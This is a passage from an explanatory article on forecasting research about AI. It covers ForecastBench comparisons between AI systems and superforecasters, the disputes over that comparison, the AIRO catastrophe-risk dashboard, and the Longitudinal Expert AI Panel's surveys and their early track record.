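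FRI also opened the benchmark to outside teams, which could give their systems web search and other tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026, systems from xAI and a company called Cassi were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The central projection for parity was still November.

Several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. The p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. For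 systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results show only that the data do not clearly separate the systems from the superforecasters, not that they are equally accurate. FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. FRI considers these questions more important because they more often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of figures.

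### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* challenged the result eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

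FRI had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and acknowledged that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by the start of December. A new round would update the baseline, but the forecasters might still not work in teams.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test much judgment, since some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on ordinary data series. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that because FRI tests many systems every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. This would be a strong objection to a claim that one system was better than superforecasters, but it matters less for a claim of parity when several systems from different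 companies get similar results.

The most serious doubt about the market scores is that a system can do well by copying the market price. Forecasters see the price from ten days before the deadline. FRI found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts. The version of Cassi's system that FRI described in January compared its forecast with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart, which improved its score by nearly 0.01.

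In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used more than 420,000 resolved forecasts to test how far this could explain the results. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of entries, none did significantly better. Without the correction, two entries did: Cassi's system, by 0.022, and the superforecasters, by 0.017. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out.

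Someone who submitted the ten-day-old price would score about 0.008 worse than the market, so copying that price cannot explain Cassi's score, although its system may have looked up newer prices. The superforecasters had also seen prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". FRI told Dominus that the price on the due date is the appropriate standard because systems with tools can look it up. The scores on market questions therefore mostly measure how much a forecaster adds to an already quite accurate price, and most AI systems add nothing.

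### People and AI on the same questions

In Metaculus's contests, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's reports of a large human lead, but the two most recent seasons do not show one.

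The best human forecasters still have an edge over individual AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The quality of forecasters also matters more than their number, since a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Even so, the Metaculus result makes it unlikely that ForecastBench's finding of rough parity comes only from the old baseline. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company.

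Access to a language model also helped people forecast more accurately in an early experiment that Karger ran with Philipp Schoenegger and others, which he described in the podcast by Rodriguez and Harris. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so the result may not extend to superforecasters or experts. Karger worried that an assistant could improve forecasts on some topics while misleading people on others. The experiment dates from the GPT-4 period, when AI systems still forecast noticeably worse than skilled people.

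### AI forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started using AI systems to forecast the risks that superforecasters and experts had argued about. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (FRI, 2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of these forecasts. FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model does its own research on the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

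The launch forecasts for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population were as follows.

| Period | AI is the immediate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The figures for 2100 are almost the same as the XPT experts' 12% for AI and 20% for any cause, and far above the superforecasters' 2.13% and 9%. This agreement can't be treated as independent support for the experts, because the XPT's results are public and the models may have seen them in training or while searching the web. The models' forecasts also differ from one another. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The experts in LEAP, FRI's series of surveys on AI, gave 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

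FRI offers the ForecastBench results as one reason to take these forecasts seriously. But ForecastBench can hardly detect errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 0.47% chance to an event whose true probability is 4.7%. If the event does not happen, the more accurate forecast scores 0.002 worse, a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025. The difference is larger if the event does happen, but such events are rare.

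Good forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the models in AIRO are also underestimating the pace of progress, their own forecasts suggest that they are underestimating the danger. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

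That adjustment is uncertain because it relies on conditional forecasts. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is now testing them on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

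## Repeated surveys of experts on AI's risks and effects

The XPT recorded what people believed during a few months of 2022. To follow how such beliefs change, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, with Karger as principal investigator. FRI plans to survey the same people roughly every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first three rounds, or "waves".

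### Who is on the panel

In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. FRI wanted the kind of experts policymakers would consult, so the group was much broader than the XPT's specialists in existential risk.

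Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people in FRI's sampling frame completed a survey. Most of the other panelists came by referral or through related lists. Of the experts who responded to the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the target group. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%.

FRI corrects for this with raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weight of each answer until the sample matches the target group on age, education, links to effective altruism and several other traits. If a type of respondent is twice as common in the sample as in the target group, each of their answers gets about half the usual weight. The weighting barely changed the results, which is reassuring, but it works only for traits that FRI measured. If worried economists are more likely to respond than unworried ones of the same age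 and background, weighting will not reveal the resulting bias.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. FRI pays experts about $167 a survey and superforecasters half as much, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

For most quantities, panelists give a central forecast and a range. This lets FRI separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree:

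total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast and the variance between them are both 100, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute equally to the total variation. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

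Profession explains little of the disagreement. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the first results, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI than people who work in the industry.

### The 23% that was not a probability

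FRI misreported one of the most prominent results of the first wave. It had described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-worthy novel and finish years of research in days or weeks. FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

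The survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the experts were forecasting a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. Her best forecast of the vote share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another expert might be certain that progress will fall between two scenarios and split the panel evenly between them. He would answer 50% for each, even though he has no doubt about how AI will progress.

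A reader raised the problem in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, pointing out that forecasting 55% of the vote for Joe Biden is not the same as giving him a 55% chance of winning. A blogger who writes as titotal then raised it with FRI and published a full explanation. FRI corrected the paper and the announcement, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

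Correcting the description doesn't fix the data, because some panelists may have misread the question as its designers did, and nobody knows how many. The same reader had also objected that "best match" is a weak standard. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose that scenario, because there is no lower option.

FRI used the odd wording because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", but FRI can count votes and reward people who predicted them well. The method is related to reciprocal scoring and has a similar weakness, because the answer mixes a belief about the world with a belief about the panel.

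### Do superforecasters and experts still disagree?

By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts on most questions about AI's progress, and on some the superforecasters expected more progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth survey wave, from April and May, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, from May and June.

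| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |

In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months.

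In the XPT, the experts' median date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. LEAP surveyed different people and asked a different question, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show that superforecasters have since moved to earlier dates than experts. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. Its definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

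The LEAP dates are also conditional. FRI first asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then asked when this would happen if it did. Asking for a probability in the first part avoids the mistake in the 23% question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, given that, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person with those views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their unconditional median would fall between those dates.

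Agreement about when AI will become powerful does not resolve the XPT groups' disagreement, which was mainly about what would happen afterwards. In LEAP, about 70% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

The harm event in the table doesn't settle the question either. The forecasters thought such an event would most likely come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. It requires 50 deaths, while a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cause more than ten million times as many. A superforecaster can expect the harm event and almost rule out the catastrophe without contradiction.

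### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave, FRI also asked about AI catastrophe, using the XPT's definition. Panelists gave separate forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. These are the median expert's probabilities.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

When no scenario was specified, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for AIRO. Both figures are roughly the weighted average of the forecasts for rapid and slow progress, with a weight of one quarter on rapid and three quarters on slow. The forecasts therefore seem consistent with each other, though this is only a rough check because it leaves out moderate progress and medians need not combine this way.

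For 2100, the slow-progress figure is close to the superforecasters' estimate in the XPT, and the rapid-progress figure is close to the experts'. But different expectations about the speed of progress explained only part of the gap between the groups in the XPT. Comparing their forecasts within each scenario would directly test how much those expectations matter, but FRI's summary of the wave gives catastrophe forecasts only for the experts. For now, LEAP's evidence that the groups have converged covers AI's progress and lesser harms, not catastrophe.

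The forecasts also do not show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as how governments behave or how intensely companies compete. Still, both optimists and pessimists on the panel gave a causal explanation, writing that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a very large one happened.

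The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Some panelists thought AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while others saw substantial risks that had little to do with AI.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress, or $46 billion with slow progress.

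### Biological risk from language models

A separate FRI study from July 2025, led by Bridget Williams, covered only the risk of a language model helping someone cause an epidemic. Its panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over a decade, those rates amount to risks of about 3% and about 14%.

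The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. Their estimate fell to 0.4% with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections on AI models. Most had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but testing during the project indicated that a model had already done so in 2025. Their estimate of 1.5% for AI at that level may therefore already apply, if they were right about how much the test matters in practice.

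### Growth, health and jobs

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and in about 14 years at 5%.

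This is still far from the explosive growth that participants in the XPT and the later debate disagreed about. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach 10% in 2050. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6%, about their growth rate in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

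Experts expected larger changes in health. They forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by 2100 in the rapid case and 85 in the slow one. They doubted that people would become more satisfied with their lives as a result. The world's average rating has stayed near 5.4 out of 10 for more than a decade, through a pandemic and a burst of inflation, and the experts' forecasts were close to that in every scenario.

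Employment forecasts from 2025 were cautious too. The median expert expected the number of jobs in a set of white-collar occupations to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That would be a marked slowdown, but far less severe than the 10–20% unemployment that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI could cause within five years.

### Early forecasts against events

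LEAP's early forecasts of AI's abilities have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant five problems out of 15 and earlier models had already solved three between them, as a reader noted in a comment.

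The experts' median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but AI had passed that score by September 2026. In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would reach about three and a half hours on METR's measure by the end of the year. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

The most striking case is the Millennium Prize problems, six of which were unsolved when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the panel in August and September 2025. In FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to Todd, AI solved a problem of this kind in September 2026, about a year after the survey.

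The 60% forecast correctly rated the event more likely than not, and on its own would earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The 10% forecast for 2027 would score a much worse 0.81. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise cannot prove that forecast unreasonable, but this one fits the pattern of the others. The result doesn't favour either side of the old dispute, because experts, superforecasters and the public had all given similar answers. Individuals differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

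FRI's official answer may come some time after the problem is solved, because the question resolves yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, credibly reports a solution. If people rather than AI are credited with the solution, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

### Why the numbers need reasons

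Like the surveys of economists that Karger takes as a model, LEAP shows policymakers when expert opinion has changed. It also records whose forecasts were right. FRI plans to repeat earlier questions from the second year on, and to check whether the panelists with the most accurate short-run forecasts hold distinctive views about the long run.

FRI collects panelists' explanations because a tracked probability is of limited use to a government that doesn't know the reasons behind it. Panelists had written 1.7 million words of explanation by the end of the third wave. On the Millennium Prize, some gave low probabilities because they thought current AI could not produce the new concepts a proof would need, a view that events have since contradicted. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which made a date of 2027 or 2030 look almost impossible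 whatever AI could do. Low probabilities given for that reason don't show whether mathematicians should prepare for a proof.

The fifth wave included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment complained that FRI's blog post on that wave left out qualifications that were in the full report.

Policymakers also need to know exactly what would count as a yes to a forecasting question. In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. FRI did not count the order as a yes, because Anthropic had already released the models.
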